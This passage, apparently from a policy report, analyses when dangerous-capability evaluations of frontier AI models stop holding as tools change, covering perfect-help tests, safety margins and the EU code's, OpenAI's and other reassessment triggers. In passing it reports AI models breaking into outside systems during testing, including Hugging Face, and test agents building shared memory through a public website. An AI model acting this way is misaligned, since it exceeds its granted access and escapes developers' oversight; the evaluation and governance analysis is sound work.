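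The same method can show which step a model has trouble with. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) describes asking a model technical questions in three ways: with no help, with the relevant facts, and with the conclusion that leads directly to the answer. If the facts raise the score a lot, the model had trouble recalling them. If the conclusion raises it much further, the model had trouble reasoning from the facts.

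In the earlier five-step example, perfect help at the weak step raises that step's chance of success from 0.02 to 1.0. The chance of completing the task then becomes 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is the most that any tool improving only that step can achieve.

This holds even if the steps are not independent. For a given version of the task, let *p* be the chance that the model gets the weak step right with some future tool, and *q* the chance that it completes everything else once that step is right. Its chance of success is *p* × *q*, which cannot exceed *q*. The perfect-help test measures *q*.

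The result also shows how reliable a tool would have to be to defeat the inability claim. With a danger threshold of 40%, it would have to get the weak step right at least 61% of the time (0.40 / 0.66). With a threshold of 70%, no tool for that step alone could defeat the claim.

The 66% is an upper bound only if the future tool doesn't affect the other steps. If the tool also returns error messages that help throughout the task, raising the success rate of the weak step to 0.8 and of each other step to 0.97, the model succeeds about 71% of the time. Or if the weak step is the third, a new program might do the last three steps at once with probability 0.95. The model then has to do only the first two steps itself, and its chance of success is 0.9² × 0.95, or about 77%.

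A tool may also allow a solution that the evaluators did not consider. *EscapeBench* (2024), another escape-room test, gives stuck agents the next action from a single sequence that people wrote in advance. These hints guarantee a way out, but a score obtained with them measures how well the agent follows that sequence, and a new tool might allow a different one.

If a model is weak at two steps, a test that helps it with only one can be badly misleading. In the earlier example, where the chances of success at two steps were 0.02 and 0.05, perfect help at the first raises the overall success rate to 3.6%, while perfect help at both raises it to 73%. Evaluators therefore have to test the model with help on every group of steps that one tool, or several together, might take over.

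*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes this kind of test on an image-captioning system. One program listed the objects and activities in the picture, another wrote possible captions from the list, and a third chose the best. The researchers paid people online to correct each program's output, then let the rest of the system continue from the corrected version.

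| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| List of objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Possible captions | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected the list to matter most, but the final choice mattered more. Correcting the output of one step also did not always help the next. When people corrected only the activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1%, because the caption-writing program sometimes turned the right words into nonsense. Correcting only the objects gave 69.1%, a little more than correcting the whole list. These differences are small enough to be chance in a sample of 1,000 images, but Nushi and colleagues saw the problem in individual captions.

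A model also has to use perfect help to benefit from it. Wiedmann and colleagues gave two models a tool that scored their current answers against the correct ones. Scores rose on every task, but only slightly on the astronomy questions, where the models kept relying on the weaker specialist. They could have done far better by answering those questions themselves, so even their score with a perfect checker was not an upper limit on what they could do.

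This method could be applied to a dangerous capability using ABLE, the protein-design benchmark. With perfect help at Gemini 3 Pro's two weakest steps (choosing what to preserve and what to change), its estimated success rate on the whole project rises from 2.7% to 30%. A tool that did only those steps could not raise it further, though the 30% figure is rough.

For some steps in biology, nobody knows the correct answer. An expert can stand in for a future design tool, but the tool may eventually outperform the expert. The test measures what the model can do with expert help, so its result isn't an upper bound on what the model could do with the tool.

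### Requiring a margin

Evaluators can also allow for tools they cannot identify by requiring the best measured score, *s*, to fall short of the threshold by at least some allowance, *g*:

> s + g < θ

One way to choose *g* is to look at how much earlier tools raised the scores of unchanged models. For example, if nine out of ten new scaffolds had added less than 20 percentage points on similar tasks, *g* might be 20. With a threshold of 60%, the model would have to score below 40%.

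But new tools can produce very large gains. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a common kind of memory error. It succeeded in 5% of cases, but with a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime it succeeded in 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An allowance of 15.6 points, the median range between coding scaffolds on public leaderboards, would have been far too small. But if evaluators always allowed for a gain of 66 points, a model would have to score below 14% to stay under a threshold of 80%, and few capable models would score that low.

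Evaluators can't avoid this problem by averaging gains across many tasks, because a tool helps much only if it fixes the weak step, as in the five-step example.

Wiedmann and colleagues measured how much such effects vary. They tested 432 configurations on each task, changing the information in the prompt, the time limit, the model size and two other settings. Changing the model size had an effect 1.25 times the usual variation between repeated runs when the task was to predict RNA structure, but only 0.17 times when it was to use images to estimate how far away galaxies are.

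Even the direction of an effect could depend on the model. With more time, the small and medium-sized models finished more often but had lower average scores, while the largest model improved on both. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, time mattered more than any other setting, whereas information had mattered most for the other models. An allowance based on one model could therefore be wrong for another, even on the same tasks.

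The margin also has to cover chance differences between runs. Among genuine attempts at the tasks, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. A single run that falls ten points short of the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the model can't reach it, even if no new tool ever appears.

Developers explain little about how they set allowances for later improvements. Google DeepMind's safety policy refers to a "safety buffer", which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) interprets as such an allowance. That review scored the policy's explanation of this point at 25% and asked for more detail on which enhancements and forecasts the company had used. The company's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it an open question how much elicitation is appropriate, because there will always be some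 way to improve a model's performance.

Astra's margins are hard to interpret on their own. It scored 0.072 below the threshold on the gene-therapy test and 0.20 below on a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein. The tests use different measures, so the larger margin may not be safer. OpenAI set its thresholds with expert advice, but a threshold does not show how much a new tool might raise a score. It would help to know how Astra did on the gene-therapy test with a graphics processor, which might let it train a better predictor.

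Another approach is to test the model on easier tasks than the dangerous one, assuming that a model that fails them cannot do the harder task. Anthropic used to do this for automated AI research. Opus 5 now passes the thresholds on all but two of those tasks, and Anthropic says that they no longer provide evidence that the model falls short of dangerous ability. Anthropic instead bases its conclusion on how the model performs in daily work at the company and on measures of how fast the company's research is progressing.

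### Can any test set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have seen the model's best possible performance. A model that fails a task could succeed after further training, with a new scaffold, or when used in a different way. It might also learn a missing skill from text in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails several component tasks may look safe, but one good set of instructions could enable it to pass them all.

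This objection holds for a claim that covers every possible configuration. A developer can avoid it by making a narrower claim, for example that the model scores below the threshold with a browser, a terminal and ten named biological programs. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that if an academic paper makes a claim about a model's capabilities but omits how the evaluators elicited them, the claim is only about the test configuration. A developer that states the configurations doesn't need to set an upper limit on what the model could do with every tool anyone might invent.

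The narrower claim must also state when it expires. It might lapse when the developer adds a tool outside the list, when the weights change, or after six months, whichever comes first. Without an expiry condition, people will keep citing the result after the product has changed. A perfect-help test can make the claim last longer by covering future tools that improve only one step. A margin can allow for minor updates to tools already on the list.

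Even if a model has only a short list of tools, users can write any prompt they like, so evaluators still have to argue that attackers could not get much more out of the model than they did. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may be possible in principle for misuse by people, because evaluators need only find what attackers could find. Evaluators may have an advantage, such as fine-tuning access or a version of the model without refusals, but they lose much of it if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important dangers or abilities.

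Their objection is harder to answer if the model itself may be the attacker, because it might use abilities that no evaluator had drawn out. It might also give itself something outside the listed configurations, such as the shared memory that agents in AISI's tests made from a public website.

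## Which changes do current rules and company policies treat as triggers?

Before releasing a model, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must explain to the regulator why its risks are acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that explanation. The code also lists access to additional tools as a possible reason to update an assessment. OpenAI's own policies and California's law contain less about tools. Under all of these rules, the developer is the first to judge whether a change matters.

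### The EU code and who has signed it

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Its Safety and Security Chapter requires companies to consider four risks for every such model: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation.

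According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the American signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's drafters wrote that they expected its duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

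A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Tools count as part of the model

Under the EU AI Office's code, one model can have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools". This leaves a developer little room to argue that adding a browser doesn't affect the model's assessment because the browser belongs to the product. In risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used version. This is close to the set of configurations *C* in an inability claim.

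The code also lists access to tools, computing power and physical systems among the possible sources of systemic risk. The code applies to models, not the systems people build from them, but it says an assessment should still consider the software into which people may foreseeably integrate the model. A company could hardly claim that it didn't foresee customers connecting its model to a terminal, though it could more plausibly claim this about a protein design tool that didn't exist yet.

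### Light tests and full assessments

Measure 1.2 of the code requires companies to run light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose themselves. They may define these points by, for example, time, training computation, stage of development, user access, the computation a model uses to answer, or affordances. A company could choose only dates and training computation, and a new tool would then not trigger a light test. But the company would have to describe and justify that choice in its safety framework, which it must give to the AI Office.

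Light tests can be automatic, and they do not have to meet the standards in the code's Appendix 3 for full evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises that appendix's elicitation requirements. Evaluators must use methods at least as good as the state of the art. The methods must match both what likely misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model, for example in the choice of tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. A full evaluation should therefore include a browser if customers will have one.

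The lower standard makes light tests easy enough to repeat often, but it also makes it easier for a model to pass by mistake. The company uses the results to help decide whether to test more thoroughly. If a light test uses an outdated scaffold, the model could score low and the company could conclude that no further work is needed, even if a test that met Appendix 3 would have found a dangerous ability.

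In a full assessment, the company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must do a full assessment before release and whenever it has to update its Model Report, the document that explains the assessment to the AI Office. It doesn't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. If the model gained access to a new DNA-analysis program, for instance, the company would have little reason to repeat its tests of political manipulation.

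### What reopens an assessment under the code

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the company's explanation would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the defeaters in a safety case. If a company argues that a model is safe partly because it cannot run laboratory software, the report should include the model gaining access to such software among these conditions.

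Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its explanation. The EU AI Office gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company listed has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, additional tools or more computation when answering.
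- People's use of the model, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- The model or a similar one has played a part in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, for example because evaluation methods have improved.

These grounds could cover every kind of change that affects an inability claim. A browser the developer adds falls under the second ground, and a customer's new scaffold could fall under the third. The fifth can apply even when nobody has changed the product, for example when a new scaffold such as Project Naptime's shows that earlier tests underestimated a model.

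The main uncertainty is what "materially" means. The glossary defines "appropriate" and "including", but not "materially". On one reading, a change in affordances is material if the model gains an important new kind of access, such as the open internet. A company would then have to update its report when it connected a browser, whatever effect the browser had. On another reading, a change is material only if it increases the risk enough to threaten the company's conclusion, so the company would first have to estimate that increase.

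The text gives some support to each reading. It lists changed affordances separately from changed capabilities, which suggests that new access can be enough. But changed affordances are only an example of the general condition, which is that the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold up. Readers are meant to interpret the code in light of its purpose, assessing and reducing systemic risk. That should settle easy cases, such as a tool that tells the model the time, but it won't settle a dispute about a faster terminal or a better search engine.

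### When the company must finish

A company that deliberately changes a model must complete the assessment and update the report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the reason for an update. A company that wants to add a terminal to its chatbot therefore has to do any necessary assessment first. If a university publishes a design program that the chatbot can already run, the company's time starts only when it learns about the program, and the code sets no specific deadline.

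The stricter deadline also doesn't apply to changes that stay inside the company. A developer that gives its own research agents wider internet access may have to update its report, but not necessarily before granting the access. Such access can be dangerous without a public release, since the models that reached real systems in July 2026 did so during tests.

Measure 3.5 of the code requires a company to monitor a model after release and gather information about the model's affordances, which reduces the company's incentive to avoid looking for changes. The suggested methods include public leaderboards, software repositories, user feedback and logs that protect privacy. These cover many of the indicators a developer could use to notice a new tool, but the company only has to take the list into account. If it sells a product built on its own model, it must also monitor the model within that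 product.

For its most capable models, a company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. This can catch changes that nobody noticed earlier. The company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one with an acceptable assessment, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month.

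### The safety margin and the exemption for similar models

Measure 4.1 requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The EU AI Office says the margin must allow for limitations in the assessment, such as under-elicitation, and for later changes, such as improvements in capability after the test. A company must describe its margin in the Model Report, but the code doesn't specify the size of this allowance, *g*, or a method for setting it.

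To count as similarly safe or safer, a model must meet three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. And it must have no known difference from the reference model, including in affordances, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

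Each version counts as a separate model for this comparison, so a company could compare a version with a browser to an earlier one without it. The third condition is useful here because the two versions might get identical scores on a benchmark that never uses the browser. The allowance for minor gains is a weakness because several small gains can add up to a large one. OpenAI made this argument when it rated ChatGPT agent High in biology.

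### How OpenAI restates the EU's triggers

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how it follows the EU code and California's law on advanced AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restates the rules on updating a Model Report, but its wording is narrower in several places:

| Subject | EU code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of change to a model | Further training, additional tools, more computation when answering | Further training |
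| Examples of change in use | Use, or integration into AI systems, changes materially | Use, or integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases risk |
| Six-month update is unnecessary if | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |
| Light tests | Throughout the model's life, at chosen trigger points | "From time to time", at appropriate trigger points |

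The examples missing from OpenAI's list may matter little, because the list is illustrative and the document is a public summary of a framework that OpenAI gives to the AI Office. Adding a browser to ChatGPT would also be an integration into OpenAI's own systems. A tool that a customer connected would have to count as a change in use.

The difference in the six-month rule is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI presents its version as the actual conditions for skipping an update. If a model gained a dozen new connectors in six months and OpenAI concluded that its capabilities were materially the same, OpenAI's wording would let the company skip the update. The code's first exception would not, because the model's affordances would have changed. The gap would be smaller if OpenAI measured capabilities with the new connectors attached, but the framework doesn't specify whether it does.

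OpenAI gives two examples of triggers for light tests: releasing an updated model, and having reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have materially changed. The second is partly circular, because a light test is one of the main ways to find out whether the risk has changed. A company that waits for a reason to test may not get one. Measurable triggers, such as the first time a model gets access to a terminal or a doubling of the longest permitted run, would avoid this problem.

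OpenAI's scale for cyber risk may also fall short of the code, which requires a company's scale to include at least one level that the model has not reached. The top level of the scale published in May has the same wording as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI says Astra has met that threshold. If the wording means the same thing in both documents, Astra has also reached the top of the scale, and OpenAI needs to add a higher level to comply with the code.

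### New features in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, unless an existing OpenAI safeguards report addresses the corresponding risks. One of its examples is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features", if the change means that the existing reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply.

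This wording could cover a browser, a terminal or a memory feature. It is less likely to cover a tool a customer adds, because that doesn't change the conditions under which OpenAI offers the model. For changes outside the company, OpenAI promises only to watch for better elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed".

Before a covered deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that it needs deeper investigation, such as tests by outside experts. The group also decides whether the framework covers a deployment when that is unclear. OpenAI's leadership has the final say on the group's recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight.

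The exception for existing safeguards reduces unnecessary work. If OpenAI already treats a model as High in biology and has suitable safeguards, it does not necessarily have to reassess the model against the High threshold when a new tool helps novices further. But the tool could still bring the model closer to Critical. Some thresholds mention tools explicitly. For example, a model can reach Critical in biology if someone can connect it to tools and equipment that let it complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. A better laboratory robot could therefore take an unchanged model over this threshold.

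According to a footnote, if a model was below High, OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of it ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. He called this a quiet reduction in the company's commitments, although he was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the document.

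Adler's criticism is compatible with the clause on enabling fine-tuning. Opening a fine-tuning service can trigger an assessment, and under the framework, evaluators should fine-tune a model themselves if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. But the framework does not require testing every fine-tuned version that follows. Testing them all would be expensive, and most are probably harmless, but even a tiny training job can unlock a hidden ability.

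### Does that wording survive the 2026 rewrite?

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its newest systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to Astra's cyber abilities and to an unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

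Two weeks later, when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, it still linked to its post about the April 2025 version, so the clause on fine-tuning and new features appears to have still been in force when OpenAI released its most capable model. The next version might not include the clause.

One measure OpenAI announced in August does depend on tools. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring has covered every use of Astra with tools since 7 August. It checks each token the model processes, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and requires about 20% more computation. The monitoring is a safeguard, not a new assessment, but it shows that a company can write a rule that takes effect when a model has tools, even if no one has measured how much they help.

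In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for three stages of a model's use. During research, OpenAI contains the model in an isolated environment. When staff begin to use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After public release, the company also guards against large-scale misuse. Moving to a new stage usually changes what the model can access, so it is a natural time to check whether the earlier assessment still applies, but adding a tool within a stage needs a separate trigger.

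### Testing on a schedule at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both scheduled tests by calendar time to catch improvements that nobody reports. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests every three months, to account for better fine-tuning and tools, and after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation adjusted for better methods. The 2024 version changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure those improvements.

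In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025, the company promised only to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its fixed triggers with a policy built around periodic risk reports, such as the one it published in August.

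A schedule works even if the developer doesn't know what has changed, which makes it useful for scaffolds that customers keep private and tools that appear under old names. But if a powerful tool comes out the day after a test, a three-month schedule leaves the old result in place for almost three months. The EU code combines a schedule with triggers, so a company has to act sooner if it learns about a material change.

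### When someone else modifies the model

A company that modifies another developer's model enough can become the provider of a new model under the AI Act, with duties of its own. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵.

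This rule is easy to apply if the figures are available, but it misses small training jobs that unlock hidden abilities. Connecting a model to a browser, a new scaffold or a protein design tool requires no training, so doing so never makes someone a provider under the rule, however much more the model can do afterwards.

The duties then stay with the original developer. If it has signed the code, a material change in how people integrate its model into other systems is still a reason to update its report. This works poorly for open-weight models, because the developer may never learn about a private modification, and whoever made it may have no duty to report it.

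### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

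The law doesn't define "substantially modified" or specify whether added tools count. Instead, it requires these larger developers to explain, in a published framework, how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Its references to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning suggest that the legislature mainly had changes to the weights in mind, so a developer could argue that adding a browser doesn't modify the model. The opposite argument is that the law is about catastrophic risk, which can increase without any change to the weights.

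OpenAI also uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement, but the framework doesn't define a substantial modification. Its section on updating Model Reports applies only to models covered by the EU's AI Act. Outside that section, OpenAI promises only occasional light tests when it releases an updated model or believes that the risk may have materially changed. The framework therefore doesn't make clear whether giving a model access to a terminal would lead to a new transparency report in California.

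New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, so developers are likely to face the same uncertainty about tools in both states.

### The triggers compared

| Change | Rule | Test or report required | Deadline | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer adds a tool that materially undermines its case | EU code | Full assessment, reusing parts that still apply | Before release | Developer |
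| Outsider builds a tool or scaffold with the same effect | EU code | Full assessment, reusing parts that still apply | A "reasonable" time after the developer learns of it | Developer |
| Model reaches a trigger point the developer has set | EU code | Light tests | At the trigger point | Developer |
| Six months pass | EU code | Updated report, for the most capable models | Every six months, with exceptions | Developer |
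| OpenAI enables fine-tuning, releases weights or adds significant features | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Automated tests, then deeper ones if needed | Before deployment | Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI has reason to think the risk has changed | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Possibly light tests | None stated | OpenAI |
| Another company trains the model further, using over a third of the original computation | Commission guidelines | The other company takes on a provider's duties | When it becomes the provider | The company modifying the model |
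| Developer substantially modifies a model | California's SB 53 | Transparency report | By the time of deployment | Developer, under its own criteria |

### Who can check the developer's decision?

The AI Office is in the best position to question a signatory's decision that a new tool doesn't matter. It receives the Model Report by the time of release, including the conditions under which the company's explanation would no longer hold. It may give the company up to 15 more business days, but it still receives an interim report with those conditions. If a company lists open internet access as such a condition and later adds a browser without updating the report, the AI Office can compare the product with the report.

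The company must also keep a description of how its model fits into AI systems, as far as it knows, for at least ten years after release, and show it to the AI Office on request. This record could help establish which tools a model had at a given time, though it won't include integrations the company never knew about.

The public sees less, because the EU AI Office's code requires a company to publish only a summary of its Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can remove sensitive information. The summary has to describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to include the conditions under which the assessment would stop being valid. Someone who depends on the model might therefore read that it is safe without learning which new tool would put that in doubt.

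Outside evaluators can partly fill this gap. Unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released versions, and to corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators could then connect a new tool and measure its effect. The company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and can't retaliate against them if they follow the code's rules. But the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and this part of the code doesn't require them to repeat their tests when a new tool appears.

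## Which changes should trigger a reassessment, and how thorough should it be?

Under the EU code, each developer chooses when to run light tests and is the first to judge whether a new tool matters. A badly chosen trigger can miss a change that makes an inability claim false, or raise a false alarm that leads evaluators to repeat an assessment that still holds. Frequent false alarms are dangerous too, because people who have investigated many of them may not look closely at the next alarm.

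### Four kinds of trigger

A developer could keep a fixed list of changes, such as connecting the model to a browser, and reassess whenever one occurs. It could run a quick test after every change and reassess if the score rises by a set amount. It could state in the safety case which conditions the argument depends on, and reassess when one stops being true. Or it could reassess on a schedule, such as every three months.

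| Trigger | What it misses | When it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Tools that nobody thought to list | When a listed change doesn't help with any dangerous task |
| Measured gain on a quick test | Gains on tasks outside the test, or too small to stand out from chance | When the score rises by chance |
| Broken condition in the safety case | Assumptions that nobody wrote down | When the condition is broader than the argument needs |
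| Calendar | Any change, until the next date | When nothing relevant has changed |

A fixed list raises more false alarms the more finely it divides up the tools. Stein's count of public tools grew by about 13,000 a month between January 2025 and February 2026, and most tools have close substitutes, so a list that treated every new tool as a change would trigger reassessments constantly. A list of ten broad changes might trigger only a few a year, but it would miss more. For example, ProteinMPNN runs from a terminal, so a model that already has a terminal could start using it without triggering an entry for terminal access.

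A developer can calculate the error rates of a trigger based on a measured gain. Suppose a model completes 6% of the tasks in a 100-task test, and the trigger is a gain of five percentage points. If the developer tests the old and new configurations in independent runs, a change with no effect will still appear to add five points or more about 9% of the time. Fifty such changes a year would produce four or five false alarms. The same trigger would miss a real gain of five points about 45% of the time.

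If a model is reassessed every quarter and an important change comes at a random time, the outdated result stays in place for about six weeks on average. If such a change comes once every two years, seven out of eight scheduled assessments will find nothing. They may still be worth running because they could catch changes that nobody noticed.

A broken condition is the trigger most closely tied to the inability claim, because the argument for the claim depends on that condition. But conditions are hard to word well. "The model has no internet access" is easy to check, but even a connection to a weather service would break it. "The model has no tool that materially helps with an attack" would cause few false alarms, but evaluators could not tell whether it was true without testing every tool. A condition between these, such as "the model cannot run protein design software", is checkable and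 relevant. If the developer writes each condition beside the claim it supports, a broken condition also shows which part of the assessment to repeat.

A developer can combine these approaches, using the recorded conditions to decide which changes matter, a quick test to sort those changes, and scheduled reassessments to catch any changes it missed.

### Should a trigger name tools or actions?

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework for governing AI agents according to their capabilities. It defines capabilities as the actions an agent can carry out with its tools and resources, rather than how well it performs them. These include running code, searching the internet, controlling a computer, making payments, publishing official statements and delegating work to other agents.

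Khoo and colleagues base rules on actions rather than tools, mainly because the two do not match one to one. Several competing services let an agent search the web, while GitHub's single MCP server lets it both read proposed changes to a program and make changes itself. Khoo and colleagues argue that separate rules for every tool would be inconsistent, overly restrictive and soon obsolete. Governing by action also lets an organisation apply more scrutiny to agents that can do more.

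Using this as a trigger would mean reassessing a model when it can first take a new kind of action. For example, the ability to send payments would count, but a second search service would not. This should greatly reduce false alarms, though Khoo and colleagues argue this without measuring the effect. They also wrote the framework for organisations that deploy agents and worry about problems such as leaked data, not to decide when an inability claim expires.

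In scientific fields, the categories of action are too broad to serve as triggers. A model that starts using a protein design program still counts as running code. The developer could add the subject to the action, so that the trigger becomes "runs software that predicts or designs biological material". This would cover design programs that nobody has written yet. It would still miss the replacement of an old program with a much better one, since the action and subject would be the same.

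### What nuclear plants must check

Other industries have had decades to work out which changes to an approved system need a new review. In the United States, the operator of a nuclear reactor submits a safety analysis report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describing the plant, its procedures and the accidents the operator has analysed. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a continuously updated online version of the rule known as 10 CFR 50.59, sets out when the operator may change the plant without asking the NRC first. It needs approval if the change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. These fall into five groups, each of which suggests a question about AI:

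| A change to a reactor needs approval if it would | Similar question about a new tool |
|---|---|
| Make an analysed accident or malfunction more than minimally more likely | Does the model succeed more often at a task that evaluators tested? |
| Make the consequences of one more than minimally worse | Could each success harm more people? |
| Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result | Could the model cause a kind of harm that evaluators never considered? |
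| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Does the tool weaken a safeguard? |
| Depart from the report's method of evaluation | Did evaluators change the way they test or score the model? |

When a change to a nuclear plant does not need NRC approval, the operator still has to write down why. It keeps records of changes until its licence ends, and sends the NRC a summary of each change and its evaluation at least every two years. AI developers could easily copy this. If evaluators decide that a new tool needs no tests, they could record their reasons so that someone else can find any mistake later.

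The criterion about methods is also useful. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, the agency's staff concluded in 1997 that an operator justifying a change had to analyse the plant before and after it with the same method. The reports that compared GPT-6 Astra's score from one harness with an older model's score from another did not follow this principle. To measure the effect of a new tool, evaluators need to run both configurations on the same tasks, with the same prompts and time limits.

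The NRC now believes that the criterion can discourage operators from adopting better methods, since doing so may require a licence amendment. Evaluators of AI models could face a similar incentive. If using a better elicitation technique triggers months of extra work, a company under pressure may prefer the old one. The NRC proposes letting operators change methods without separate approval if they follow an approved programme for checking that their methods are credible.

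The agency also proposed letting operators use calculated risk figures, such as the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that a change makes accidents only minimally more likely. It did not allow this when it wrote the current rule in 1999. Public comments were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the agency's chairman hoped to have a final rule under review around the end of the year or early in 2027. The nuclear industry can base its risk figures on decades of operating data. AI developers have far less data, so a trigger based on the calculated probability of a catastrophe would rely mostly on guesswork.

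The comparison has other limits. An operator controls changes to its own reactor, and engineers can often predict a new valve's effect from its design. A developer usually has to test a new tool to learn its effect, and a customer may have connected it already. The criterion about new types of accident would also raise too many false alarms, because once a model has a terminal, a cautious evaluator can always imagine some new kind of harm.

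### Planned changes to medical software

If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a medical device that uses AI, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their effects.

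An earlier edition of the FDA guidance specifies that the part about testing includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the manufacturer must consider the risks of its changes individually and cumulatively. It needs a new submission if it makes any change outside the plan or does not follow the plan exactly.

An AI developer could write such a plan for its own products. When it first assesses a model, it might state that it intends to give the model a terminal in the spring, and specify which tests it will run beforehand and which score would stop the launch. It would then have chosen the pass mark before it knew the result or announced a launch date.

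This works only for changes that the developer plans. The developer cannot describe a tool that a customer will write next year, or set a suitable test for it. A medical device also has a defined use, such as finding tumours in one type of scan, so the manufacturer can collect test data that represents its patients. A general model has many uses, and its developer cannot collect test data for all of them.

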